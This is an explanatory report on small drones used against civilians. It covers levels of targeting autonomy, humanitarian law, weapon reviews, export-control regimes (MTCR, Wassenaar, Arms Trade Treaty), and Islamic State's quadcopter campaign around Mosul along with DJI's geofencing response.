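# Small drones used against civilians: growing autonomy, documented harm and the gap in the rules

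## How small drones work and what law already governs them

Cheap small drones have become a leading cause of civilian death in several wars. In most cases investigators have documented, a pilot was watching live video of the person or vehicle the drone struck. Software has begun to take over the choice of target.

Evidence about software that chooses targets is newer and much thinner than the extensive evidence about drones flown by pilots. In *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) reported that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, and that most of these attacks involved drones with a live camera. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study of six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) found that drones were now the largest cause of civilian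 deaths in several of them. In the study's foreword, the council's head, Jan Egeland, cites at least one reported case in which a drone with onboard artificial intelligence "apparently selected a target without human oversight".

### The main types of drone

A short-range drone is a small uncrewed aircraft, usually flown from within about 30 km, that either drops a munition or explodes on impact. The two most important designs are the camera quadcopter and the first-person-view (FPV) drone. The quadcopter is the four-rotor machine that photographers and hobbyists buy. Its pilot, watching a screen some kilometres away, can hover it over a target, release a small munition and fly it home to use again. The FPV drone was developed from racing drones. Its pilot sees the view from the drone's nose, often through goggles, and steers it into the target, where the explosion destroys it.

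Short-range drones can fly up to about 30 km, according to HRMMU, because the control signal fades with distance and a battery lasts around an hour. About a year earlier they reached only some 10 km past the front line, so the longer range exposed many more towns and villages. They can fly faster than 100 km/h. They carry a small payload, typically a grenade, mortar shell or improvised munition, but pilots can place it very precisely, even through the windscreen of a moving car. A few have no camera and follow a programmed satellite-navigation route.

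A long-range attack drone is a different weapon from a small drone, though news reports often call both "drones". It is a larger, one-way aircraft with wings and an engine, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia also builds. It usually flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch, and normally nobody watches the target as the drone arrives.

| | Camera quadcopter | FPV drone | Long-range attack drone |
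|---|---|---|---|
| How it strikes | Drops a munition from above | Dives and explodes | Flies to a fixed point and explodes |
| Range | Up to about 30 km | Up to about 30 km | Hundreds of kilometres |
| Time in the air | Up to about an hour | Often much less than an hour | Several hours |
| Payload | One or more small munitions | Usually a few kilograms at most | Tens of kilograms |
| Control link | Radio, with live video | Radio or optical fibre, with live video | Usually none needed after launch |
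| Rough cost | One to several thousand dollars | Several hundred dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars |

The costs in the table are orders of magnitude, and published estimates vary widely.

Casualty counts have to separate short-range from long-range drones because the two kill in different ways. After a long-range drone hits a block of flats, investigators need to know who chose the coordinates, how accurate the navigation was and whether air defences knocked the drone off course, whereas after an FPV drone hits a cyclist, they need to know what the pilot saw. A merged total would also hide patterns in who is harmed. HRMMU found that men made up about two-thirds of the people killed or injured by short-range drones, against 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region. It suggested that pilots may be assuming that any man they see is a soldier. Another possible explanation is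 that more men than women are outdoors or on the roads near the front.

### Four steps from pilot to software

Drones differ in how much of an attack a person still controls. A four-step scale is enough to describe how this has changed in recent years.

At the first step, a person makes all the decisions. They pilot the drone, find the target, decide to strike and guide the drone or its munition until impact.

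The next step is automated navigation, in which software holds the drone steady or flies it along a route to a point on the map. The operator no longer chooses the path from moment to moment. Hobby drones have worked this way for years, and so do long-range attack drones. The person who chose an attack drone's target did so hours before impact and perhaps a thousand kilometres away.

With last-mile guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone onto it. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The pilot still chooses the target but no longer controls the final approach and, if the link is lost, cannot call off the attack when a civilian comes into view.

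At the last step the drone is self-targeting. A person chooses an area, a time and a kind of target, and the software selects the particular object or person to strike. No person then decides whether that car or that person is a lawful target at that moment, a decision on which the law of armed conflict depends. Self-targeting predates current artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy could find and attack radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s. But a working military radar is nearly always a military target and gives off a signal that few civilian objects resemble, whereas a van may be civilian and look no different from a military one.

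The same drone model can operate with different levels of autonomy at different times. According to Just Security, the Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each strike. Investigators may therefore learn from wreckage what a drone could do but not what it did in a given attack.

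### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Diplomats and soldiers argue about "autonomous weapon systems" rather than using the four-step scale. Two definitions show where they agree and disagree.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition but also describes how such a weapon works. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), after a person switches the weapon on, it strikes when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who launched it therefore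 does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. The ICRC (2026) restated its definition in March 2026 in words even closer to the American ones.

Both definitions cover drones that select their own targets and exclude those with less autonomy. The Department of Defense classes a weapon that homes in on a target its operator selected as "semi-autonomous". The ICRC says that automated navigation, or locking on to a target that someone has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous. Neither definition depends on whether the weapon uses artificial intelligence. Under both, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human supervisor can switch it off, and the ICRC notes that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in use today.

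The definitions differ in borderline cases. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas the American directive does not apply to them. More important for drones, the Department of Defense lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a general class such as "tanks of this model" does not. Just Security points out that this distinction quickly blurs. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether a human has selected those targets. The directive also classes some munitions that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, if the crew's tactics make it likely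 that only the chosen targets will be in view. The ICRC might well call such a weapon autonomous, because a sensor determines which object it hits.

The two institutions also use their definitions for different purposes. The American definition mainly determines whose approval a weapon needs. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and three again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in urgent cases, and certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles need no such approval. Whoever commands or operates any of these weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. American policy does not require a human to approve each strike, though people often read the standard that way. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, calls this reading a myth in *Autonomous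 Weapon Systems*. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, and also any whose effects their users cannot predict and explain.

US policy on autonomous weapons is changing. When the defence department rewrote its 2012 directive in 2023, it dropped the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023), though the glossary still defines an operator as a person. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the risks of a rushed revision, including one that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for widening the definition to cover software that combines sensor data and picks targets, whatever weapon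 then fires. The ICRC's 2025 paper excludes tools that only assist a human decision. A piloted FPV drone that strikes a car from a computer-generated list would therefore not count as autonomous under either the current US definition or the ICRC's.

### One pilot, one car

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds every party to a war whatever weapon it uses. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties. The ICRC regards the core of these rules as customary law that also binds states outside the treaty. They require distinction, proportionality and precautions, and they apply, for example, to an FPV pilot watching a grey family car leave a village near the front line.

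Distinction means that the pilot may attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature, but a family car meets it only through use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army uses to take soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. So the pilot needs to know who is in the car now, not just that soldiers drove it yesterday.

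Drone pilots often will not know whether a target is civilian. In case of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is a civilian object. The pilot must then hold fire. The ICRC describes the customary rule in slightly looser terms, as a duty to assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. Under either version, a male driver, a fast car or a road close to the fighting would be weak grounds for a strike. A leaflet or social-media post declaring that drones will hit every vehicle in the district would not strengthen those grounds, because a warning does not turn a civilian into a lawful target.

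Now suppose that the pilot can see a uniformed soldier driving, with a woman and a child behind. The soldier is a lawful target, so whether the attack is lawful depends on proportionality. The pilot, or the commander giving the order, must not attack if the expected harm to the passengers would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage of killing one soldier. The law gives no formula for this comparison, and reasonable commanders disagree about close cases. They must judge before the attack, based on what they can foresee, and the actual result does not change whether the attack was lawful.

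Before and during a strike, the pilot must take precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the moment and method that put civilians least at risk, and call off the attack if the picture changes. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a camera makes many more precautions feasible. A drone pilot can follow the car for several minutes, look at who gets in and out, let it pass the bus stop, and pull away during the dive, while a gun crew shelling the same road from 20 km away cannot look through the car's windows. The same duty therefore requires more of a pilot with a live picture than of almost anyone else who fires from a distance.

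Soldiers sometimes make it harder for drone pilots to tell them from civilians. HRMMU found Ukrainian soldiers using unmarked cars and members of the Russian forces using civilian cars and clothes. Those soldiers breach their duty to distinguish themselves from civilians, but the pilot must still check that a target is military.

In this example, if software only flies the drone to the village, the pilot still looks at the car before attacking. With last-mile guidance, the pilot looks earlier, when marking the car, and a strike that was lawful then may be unlawful by the time the drone arrives. With a self-targeting drone, nobody looks at the car. The ICRC concludes that whoever activates such a weapon must be satisfied in advance that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. Activating one against enemy troop carriers where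 civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, and the ICRC considers a weapon that hunts for converted utility trucks especially likely to hit families fleeing in similar ones. It doubts even more that sensors can tell when fighters are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, both of which give them legal protection. It adds that the duty of precaution may require a commander to choose a piloted weapon where one is available and would spare civilians.

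This reasoning depends on when an "attack" begins, and states dispute whether that is when someone switches the weapon on or when it fires. Pilots who could see clearly have attacked people in cars, buses and ambulances, so a defender of automation could object that software restricted to recognising tanks would kill fewer civilians than those pilots do. That may be right for tanks in open country, and the ICRC would allow such use under strict limits. The argument is much weaker for cars and people, whose status depends on facts that a target profile does not contain.

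### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC (2016) explains that each state needs, at a minimum, a formal and standing procedure for these reviews. It urges governments to share how they conduct reviews but does not insist that they publish the results.

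Outsiders can see very little of how states review new weapons in practice. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) used a questionnaire sent to governments and describes the procedures of nine countries, all Western. More than 170 states are bound by the Protocol, but most probably have no standing review procedure. Although the United States has not joined the Protocol, the Department of Defense's own rules require legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

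Article 36 is a poor fit for small drones in two ways. First, reviewers assess a weapon in its normal or expected use. An FPV drone with a good camera would pass easily because a careful pilot can aim it better than most weapons, but the review does not prevent a careless or malicious pilot from flying it into a bus. Second, the ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review whenever a change alters how a weapon selects or strikes targets. New software can move a drone from last-mile guidance to self-targeting without any visible change to the aircraft, and an army that updates its drones often would need its lawyers to review each such change. Armed groups are not parties to the Protocol and have no duty to conduct these reviews, although the rules on attacks bind them too.

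### War crimes and crimes against humanity

Not every breach of the rules on attacks is a crime for which a court can convict a person. A war crime is a serious violation of the law of armed conflict that carries individual criminal responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, war crimes include intentionally directing attacks at civilians or at properly marked medical staff and vehicles. Intent can be hard to establish. If the pilot in the example took the grey car for an army vehicle after a hasty glance, the pilot failed to take proper precautions and probably broke the law. If the pilot saw an elderly couple with shopping bags and struck anyway, that single strike was a war crime.

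Under the Rome Statute, acts such as murder and the forcible transfer of a population are crimes against humanity when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The attack must follow from the policy of a state or organisation, and the perpetrator must know of the attack. It need not take place during a war. The killing of the couple would be murder as a crime against humanity if the pilot's unit was hitting civilian cars day after day under a policy of emptying the district, and if the pilot knew this. A prosecutor would have to prove the pattern as well as the strike, because a single video can be strong evidence of a war crime but cannot establish a policy.

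### How UN bodies verify a casualty

A "verified" casualty is one that UN staff have checked for themselves. For *Deadly Drones*, HRMMU visited places under attack, interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical workers and local officials, and compared their accounts with published material. It also worked out where more than 100 Russian drone videos from Kherson region were filmed. Its staff must establish that the person was a civilian and which weapon caused the harm. The UN human rights office, to which HRMMU belongs, counts a casualty when there are reasonable grounds to believe it happened as described, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, applies a similar standard to establish what crimes took place and who is responsible. HRMMU leaves out cases its staff cannot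 yet confirm, so it writes "at least" before its totals. The undercount is also uneven. Russian forces and their supporters post strike videos online, while footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied territory was not public. HRMMU had no access to Russia, and the authorities there did not consistently report casualties by type of weapon. The 395 deaths and 2,635 injuries are therefore a minimum for Ukraine, including its occupied regions, and exclude anyone a drone killed or injured in Russia.

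## Export controls written for missiles and large drones, 1987 to 2016

The law of armed conflict governs how a pilot uses a drone. Export controls apply earlier, when a government decides whether a company may sell a drone or its parts abroad. Three international arrangements from this period cover some drones: the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arms Trade Treaty. They were designed with nuclear missiles, advanced military technology, and the heavy weapons and rifles of conventional war in mind. Their controls depend on range, payload, flight time or type of weapon, and most do not cover a cheap drone that can kill everyone in a car.

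### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Group of Seven industrial countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 its members extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The regime also covers large drones because they can deliver a warhead much as a cruise missile does. Its list of controlled goods, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), classes cruise missiles as a kind of uncrewed aircraft.

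A drone belongs to Category I, the most sensitive part of the list, if it can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The American MQ-9 Reaper meets both conditions. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer wants the aircraft for. Under the MTCR guidelines, a government should approve a sale only on rare occasions, after the buyer's government has given binding undertakings, and must itself take responsibility for seeing that the buyer sticks to the stated use. Each government still makes the final decision, and members have completely ruled out only the export of production facilities for Category I systems. In 2020 the United States began to treat some large drones more leniently, which critics said could weaken the regime, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

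Category II adds complete drones that can fly at least 300 km with any payload, along with many components and materials. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a handbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that the weight condition was dropped because chemical and biological weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no heavy payload. The same concern explains the control on drones with spraying equipment that holds more than 20 litres, even those with a short range. Members need to license Category II exports but have more freedom to approve them. A Shahed-type attack drone that flies hundreds of kilometres with tens of kilograms of explosive would fall in Category II.

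Since 2003 members have also had to keep a "catch-all" control, which lets officials demand a licence for goods that are not on the list. It applies only if the goods may be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction, so it does not cover hobby drones shipped to soldiers who will use them to drop grenades.

The MTCR has 35 members, among them the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and, since 2016, India. Iran, which designed the Shahed, is not a member, and neither are North Korea and Pakistan. Israel has not joined but has promised to keep its controls in line with the regime. China applied in 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, but the members have never admitted it. Members make all decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an applicant or a change to the list. The regime is an informal understanding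 with no legal force, no secretariat and no provisions for checking compliance. If one member refuses an export, the others are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, through which 17 Western-aligned countries had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Governments agreed to create it in December 1995 and included Russia, one of COCOM's former targets. Its stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and of dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. It keeps a list for each kind of goods, and members write both lists into their national law.

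Drones without a specific military design come under the dual-use list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers an uncrewed aircraft designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight if it also meets either of two conditions:

- it can stay in the air for an hour or more;
- it can stay up for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, and can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more.

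Members calculate flight time for still air at sea level. Governments presumably added the gust condition to separate sturdy professional aircraft from toys. In January 2026 the United States repeated both conditions word for word in a rule that eased licensing for drones in the 30-to-60-minute band (Federal Register, 2026). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), from the December meeting, does not name drones among the entries that members had updated.

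The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 member states, including Russia, Ukraine, Turkey, India and the United States. Israel, Iran and China are not members, though Chinese factories make most of the world's consumer drones. Members change the control lists by consensus, and SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed several additions in recent years. Each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Members tell each other about some of their refusals, but a refusal by one does not oblige another to refuse a similar sale, and nobody can punish a member that sells too freely.

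### The Arms Trade Treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and it entered into force in December 2014. Unlike the two older arrangements, it legally binds its members. It also requires them to consider what a buyer might do to civilians. Article 6 forbids a government to approve an export if it knows at the time that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed against civilians. In other cases, Article 7 requires the government to assess before export whether the buyer could use the weapons to commit or help commit serious violations of the law of armed conflict or human rights law, and to consider whether any measures could reduce that risk. If an "overriding" risk remains, the government must refuse the export. The treaty does not define "overriding", and the exporting government makes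 the judgement.

This would be the most relevant test for a sale of attack drones to an army with a record of hitting civilian cars, but it applies only to the eight categories of weapons that the *UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. The treaty does not list drones by name.

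Whether the Arms Trade Treaty covers armed drones depends on its definitions. For the treaty's first seven weapons categories, national definitions must cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms covered when the treaty entered into force, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. The Register is a voluntary record of arms transfers that dates from 1991. Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty* cites a UN expert group that concluded in 2006 that "combat aircraft" already included uncrewed ones. In 2013 another group, with officials from 15 countries including the United States, Russia and China, recommended that states report armed drones under both combat aircraft and attack helicopters, according to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. The Register's own text named uncrewed combat aircraft only in 2016, too late to raise the treaty's legal minimum.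 The case that the treaty covers a Reaper is still strong, but it is much weaker for a four-rotor drone that weighs a few kilograms.

More than 110 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty, including most of Europe and, since 2020, China. Russia, India and Iran have not. The United States signed in 2013 but never ratified, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to. Members try to decide by consensus but can amend the treaty by a three-quarters vote if that fails, so no single state can block a change, unlike in the other two arrangements. They can also review the treaty's scope in light of new technology, and SIPRI (2021) urged them to work out how to do so. In March 2026, the campaign group Control Arms wrote in *ATT Scope* (2026) that some had thought the treaty's list of weapons too limited and out of date when states adopted it. Members report on their arms exports, but the treaty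 has no inspectors or penalties, and enforcement depends on each country's own officials and courts.

### Two small drones against the tests

An FPV drone might have a range of about 30 km, a payload of a few kilograms and a flight time of 20 minutes, and a commercial camera quadcopter can stay up for about 45 minutes.

| Test | FPV drone | Camera quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR Category I: 500 kg to 300 km | Outside, on both figures | Outside, on both figures |
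| MTCR Category II: 300 km, any payload | Outside, on range | Outside, on range |
| Wassenaar dual-use list | Outside, on flight time | Usually outside, on wind |
| Wassenaar munitions list | Inside if built for military use | Outside as sold |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Arguable if armed | Outside as sold |

Both drones fall far short of the MTCR's 300 km range threshold. Members measure range as the greatest one-way distance an aircraft could fly on its fuel or battery, ignoring the limits of its radio link. At 100 km/h for 20 minutes, the FPV drone covers about 33 km. To reach 300 km in under an hour, it would have to fly faster than 300 km/h. Members must also consider whether an aircraft could fly further with a lighter load, but neither drone would come near 300 km even with no payload. In its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security states that drones below the range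 and payload figures are not MTCR-controlled.

Both drones meet the opening condition of Wassenaar's dual-use entry, since their pilots fly them by video well beyond what the naked eye can see. The FPV drone is not covered, because it cannot stay up for 30 minutes. The quadcopter can, so whether it is covered depends on how much wind it can handle. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the consumer market, rates its Mavic 3 for 46 minutes of flight and winds of 12 metres per second. That is 43.2 km/h, about 3 km/h below the threshold. A quadcopter that met the wind threshold, or flew for over an hour, would need a licence for export from a Wassenaar member. China is not a member, so its exports are governed by its own law.

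The munitions list does cover some FPV drones. The Canadian version, from Global Affairs Canada, includes uncrewed aircraft "specially designed or modified for military use", with no minimum range or flight time. So a company in a member state needs a licence to export FPV drones built as weapons, however small they are. A company that sells racing drones to hobbyists doesn't need one, even if a soldier later straps a grenade to one of the drones, because that modification takes place after the drone has left the exporting country.

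An unarmed quadcopter with a camera does not fall into any of the Arms Trade Treaty's eight categories of weapons. It is less clear whether an armed FPV drone does. The Register's definition of combat aircraft refers to fixed or variable-geometry wings, which most FPV drones lack, and its definition of an attack helicopter requires an integrated fire-control and aiming system. But its missile category starts at a range of 25 km and includes remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of missiles, so an FPV drone that can hit a target 30 km away might qualify as a missile, while one with a 10 km range would not. The treaty encourages members to apply its rules to the widest possible range of conventional arms, so a government could choose to include every armed drone.

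### Motors, flight controllers, cameras and radio links

Controls are weaker still for the separate parts from which soldiers and volunteers often assemble FPV drones. Most MTCR entries under headings that sound relevant, such as flight control systems and telemetry and telecontrol equipment, concern equipment designed or modified for the long-range systems elsewhere on the list. The propulsion section covers jet and rocket engines, not small electric motors. Where an entry covers only "specially designed" equipment, a part qualifies only if it has no other function or use, which excludes a motor that also suits a racing drone.

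Two of the four lines for related equipment and components in Wassenaar's drone entry have been empty since 2014. The other two cover equipment for turning crewed aircraft into uncrewed ones and engines for flight above 15,240 metres, neither of which relates to small drones.

Other parts of the dual-use list cover some components because of what they can do, whatever aircraft carries them. Cameras are the most likely to be covered. Ordinary daylight video cameras are not controlled, but members control many thermal cameras, depending on sensor performance. Thermal cameras let a pilot see people at night. Some radios need a licence because of how they transmit or encrypt signals, but the simple video and control links in hobby drones generally do not. The flight controller, the small circuit board that keeps a quadcopter level, uses motion sensors similar to those in phones, which are far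 less precise than those covered by the navigation entries. Its software is often free to download, and the list exempts software in the public domain.

The Arms Trade Treaty applies to parts only when the seller exports them in a form that allows the buyer to assemble one of the listed weapons. A complete kit for an armed drone might count, if the treaty covers the drone itself, but a box of motors would not.

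Some of these exemptions are deliberate. Hundreds of thousands of farmers, film crews and hobbyists buy the same parts, and officials who had to license each shipment would have little time left for missiles. Wider controls would also have done little without China's participation. But the exemptions depend only on what a product is, so they ignore who is buying it, how many they are buying and why. Governments started to change this after 2022.

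### The Joint Declaration of 2016

In February 2015 the US State Department introduced what it called "stringent" export rules for American military drones, and said it would work with other countries on international standards. On 5 October 2016 it published a declaration on the export and use of armed drones, supported by 44 other countries.

The declaration, reproduced in full in CNAS's *Joint Declaration* (2016), is less than a page long. The signatories recognised that the law of armed conflict and human rights law apply to armed drones as they do to other weapons. They agreed on the importance of exporting them responsibly, following existing export-control arrangements and considering the buyer's record of meeting its international obligations. They supported voluntary openness about exports "where appropriate" and agreed to keep discussing how states transfer and use these aircraft.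 They added that none of this should undermine any state's legitimate interest in making, selling or buying armed drones. A State Department spokesman called the declaration a "political commitment", according to AINonline's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016).

Britain, Germany, Italy, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria and Ukraine were among the first signatories, and 48 countries had signed by the end of the month. China and Israel, two of the main exporters, did not sign. Neither did Russia, Brazil, or France and the United Arab Emirates, which were buying drones (Jensen 2016, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*).

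In a statement that Jensen quoted, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called the declaration a needed effort but said it set too low a bar for responsible transfer and use. An analysis in Lawfare predicted that it would do little to slow the spread of armed drones and might hurt American foreign policy by holding back American exports. Both criticisms mainly concerned aircraft like the Reaper. The declaration covered drones that carry weapons or "equipment related uniquely to" delivering them, which excludes an unmodified camera quadcopter. An armed FPV drone would count, but the signatories had promised only to follow existing export controls, which mostly do not apply to such drones.

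The State Department described the declaration as the basis for more detailed international standards, with talks to begin in the spring of 2017. Those talks do not seem to have produced agreed standards.

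## Armed groups adopt hobby drones and a first autonomous attack is alleged, 2016 to 2021

While governments were drafting promises about aircraft like the Reaper, Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was arming ordinary camera quadcopters. In October 2016 two Kurdish soldiers were examining one of the group's drones when a bomb hidden inside it killed them. That month Iraqi forces began their battle to retake Mosul, the largest city the group held. By January 2017 Islamic State's drone pilots were dropping grenades on the Iraqi forces.

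### Quadcopters over Mosul

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is the fullest account of the programme. Rassler dates its peak to spring 2017, when the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations forces, recalled a 24-hour period with about 70 drones in the air, including 12 overhead at one point. American jets controlled the sky, but the quadcopters flew far below them, and troops could only shoot back with small arms. The group's pilots also corrected mortar fire from the air and guided suicide bombers driving through the streets.

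The monthly figures may be unreliable. One of Rassler's sources for them is Nick Waters, who described the armed drones of the Mosul offensive in Bellingcat's *Death From Above* (2017). Waters later built a database of attacks that Islamic State had publicised and counted more than 200 for all of 2017, as he explained in The New Arab's *Killer toys*. His total relies on the group's own claims. Four months at 60 attacks a month would already exceed it, so either the group left many attacks unpublicised or the monthly figures are too high.

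Its videos are an even weaker guide to accuracy. One from January 2017 shows nearly a dozen munitions falling close to their targets, but the Combating Terrorism Center warned that such videos were propaganda, edited to leave out the misses and the drones that soldiers had shot down.

Evidence of the harm comes from officials, doctors and residents, and nobody checked it in the way that HRMMU later did in Ukraine. Rassler cites military officials who said the drone bombs killed more than a dozen people in all, and he adds that they injured dozens more. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least 10 patients a day with drone injuries. If that was right even for a few weeks, "dozens" is much too low. Rassler does not separate soldiers from civilians, but civilians clearly lived in fear of the drones. One resident said that people checked the sky every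 second when they left the house, and had no time to run.

The death toll was small compared with the hundreds of civilian deaths that HRMMU later verified in Ukraine. The campaign was also short. In September 2017 observers reported only seven sightings of the group's drones. By then the group had lost Mosul, and US aircraft had bombed its drone workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who ran the supply.

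### How the group bought its drones

Islamic State kept extensive records of its drone program. A researcher in Iraq obtained 21 of the group's documents, which the Combating Terrorism Center sorted into four kinds: accounts of drone use, equipment lists and purchase requests, receipts, and permission papers (C4ISRNET, 2017). Some date from 2015, well before the first deadly attack, and a standard form included "bombing" as a mission type. The 21 documents are probably a fraction of what existed. Other financial records from Mosul showed that the group spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment.

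Two investigations traced the purchases. The first drew on evidence from an American terrorism trial. Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, used electronics and web-services companies in Britain as fronts to buy drone parts, rocket parts and counter-surveillance equipment from at least nine firms in the United States and Canada between October 2014 and August 2015. Sujan ordered under invented names and had several parcels sent to Sanliurfa in southern Turkey, about an hour's drive from a border town that the group controlled. On one day in March 2015, he placed the same order of about $1,376 with one company twelve times.

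These sales seem to have been legal. Rassler records that one company cancelled an order because the delivery address did not match the payment account, and that Turkish officials stopped and returned one shipment. An FBI agent told him that the group probably wanted this equipment to defend itself against American drones, so the equipment may have had little to do with the bombs over Mosul. Sujan died in a US drone strike in December 2015. Spanish police allege that Sobuj went on to ship drones and components from Spain until they arrested him in September 2017.

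The second investigation began with drones that Islamic State had already used. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, used the serial numbers of nine quadcopters to identify seven retailers based in, or selling online from, Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. Somebody bought one of the nine through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated it that November, apparently in the United Kingdom. Investigators found it soon afterwards in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq.

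None of those seven retailers was among the brothers' nine suppliers. Rassler thinks the group may have had several purchasing networks or may have changed suppliers over time, and nine drones are too few to tell which. Together the investigations identified at least 16 sellers in at least seven countries. Export licensing worked poorly against such a network because ordinary quadcopters mostly fell below the thresholds and each seller saw a small civilian order. Suspicious signs, such as repeated orders and an address near a front line, were visible only to someone who looked at the buyer.

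### No-fly zones written into software

The drone maker DJI responded with software restrictions. Its drones already had geofencing, which the company introduced in 2013 to keep careless hobbyists away from airports and prisons. The drone used satellite navigation to compare its position with a map of restricted areas, the app warned the pilot, and the drone would not enter (Fortune, 2015). Users who had verified their identity could unlock some zones. In early 2017 DJI added zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria. In May it began to require owners to log in and activate their drones. An unactivated drone would send no live video and would stay within 50 metres of its pilot.

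The effect of the zones cannot be measured from the published evidence. DJI had introduced them by late April, around the peak of the attacks, and in June a soldier near Raqqa, the group's capital in Syria, still expected 15 or 16 bombings a day. The later decline in attacks coincided with the group's loss of territory and the American air strikes.

Geofencing could never have done much against a determined armed group, because the restriction exists only in DJI's software and does not affect drones from other makers or ones the group built itself. The British newspaper The Independent reported that investigators from Conflict Armament Research had found an abandoned drone production line in the Iraqi city of Ramadi in February 2016. People with programming skills could also alter DJI's software. Because the zones restricted flights by location, whichever side the pilot was on, they might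 also have grounded the quadcopters that Iraqi soldiers were flying against the group.

DJI has since abandoned most of the system. In January 2024 it began to replace its own restrictions in Britain and parts of the European Union with official airspace maps. On 13 January 2025 it turned its no-fly zones in the United States into "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025), where pilots see an alert but can fly on (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*). In November 2025 it extended the change to "all remaining No-Fly Zones" worldwide and said it would close its unlocking service early in 2026 (DJI, 2025). That would include the zones over Iraq and Syria, although the announcement does not mention them. According to DroneDJ (2025), the change ends hard take-off blocks, even near airports.

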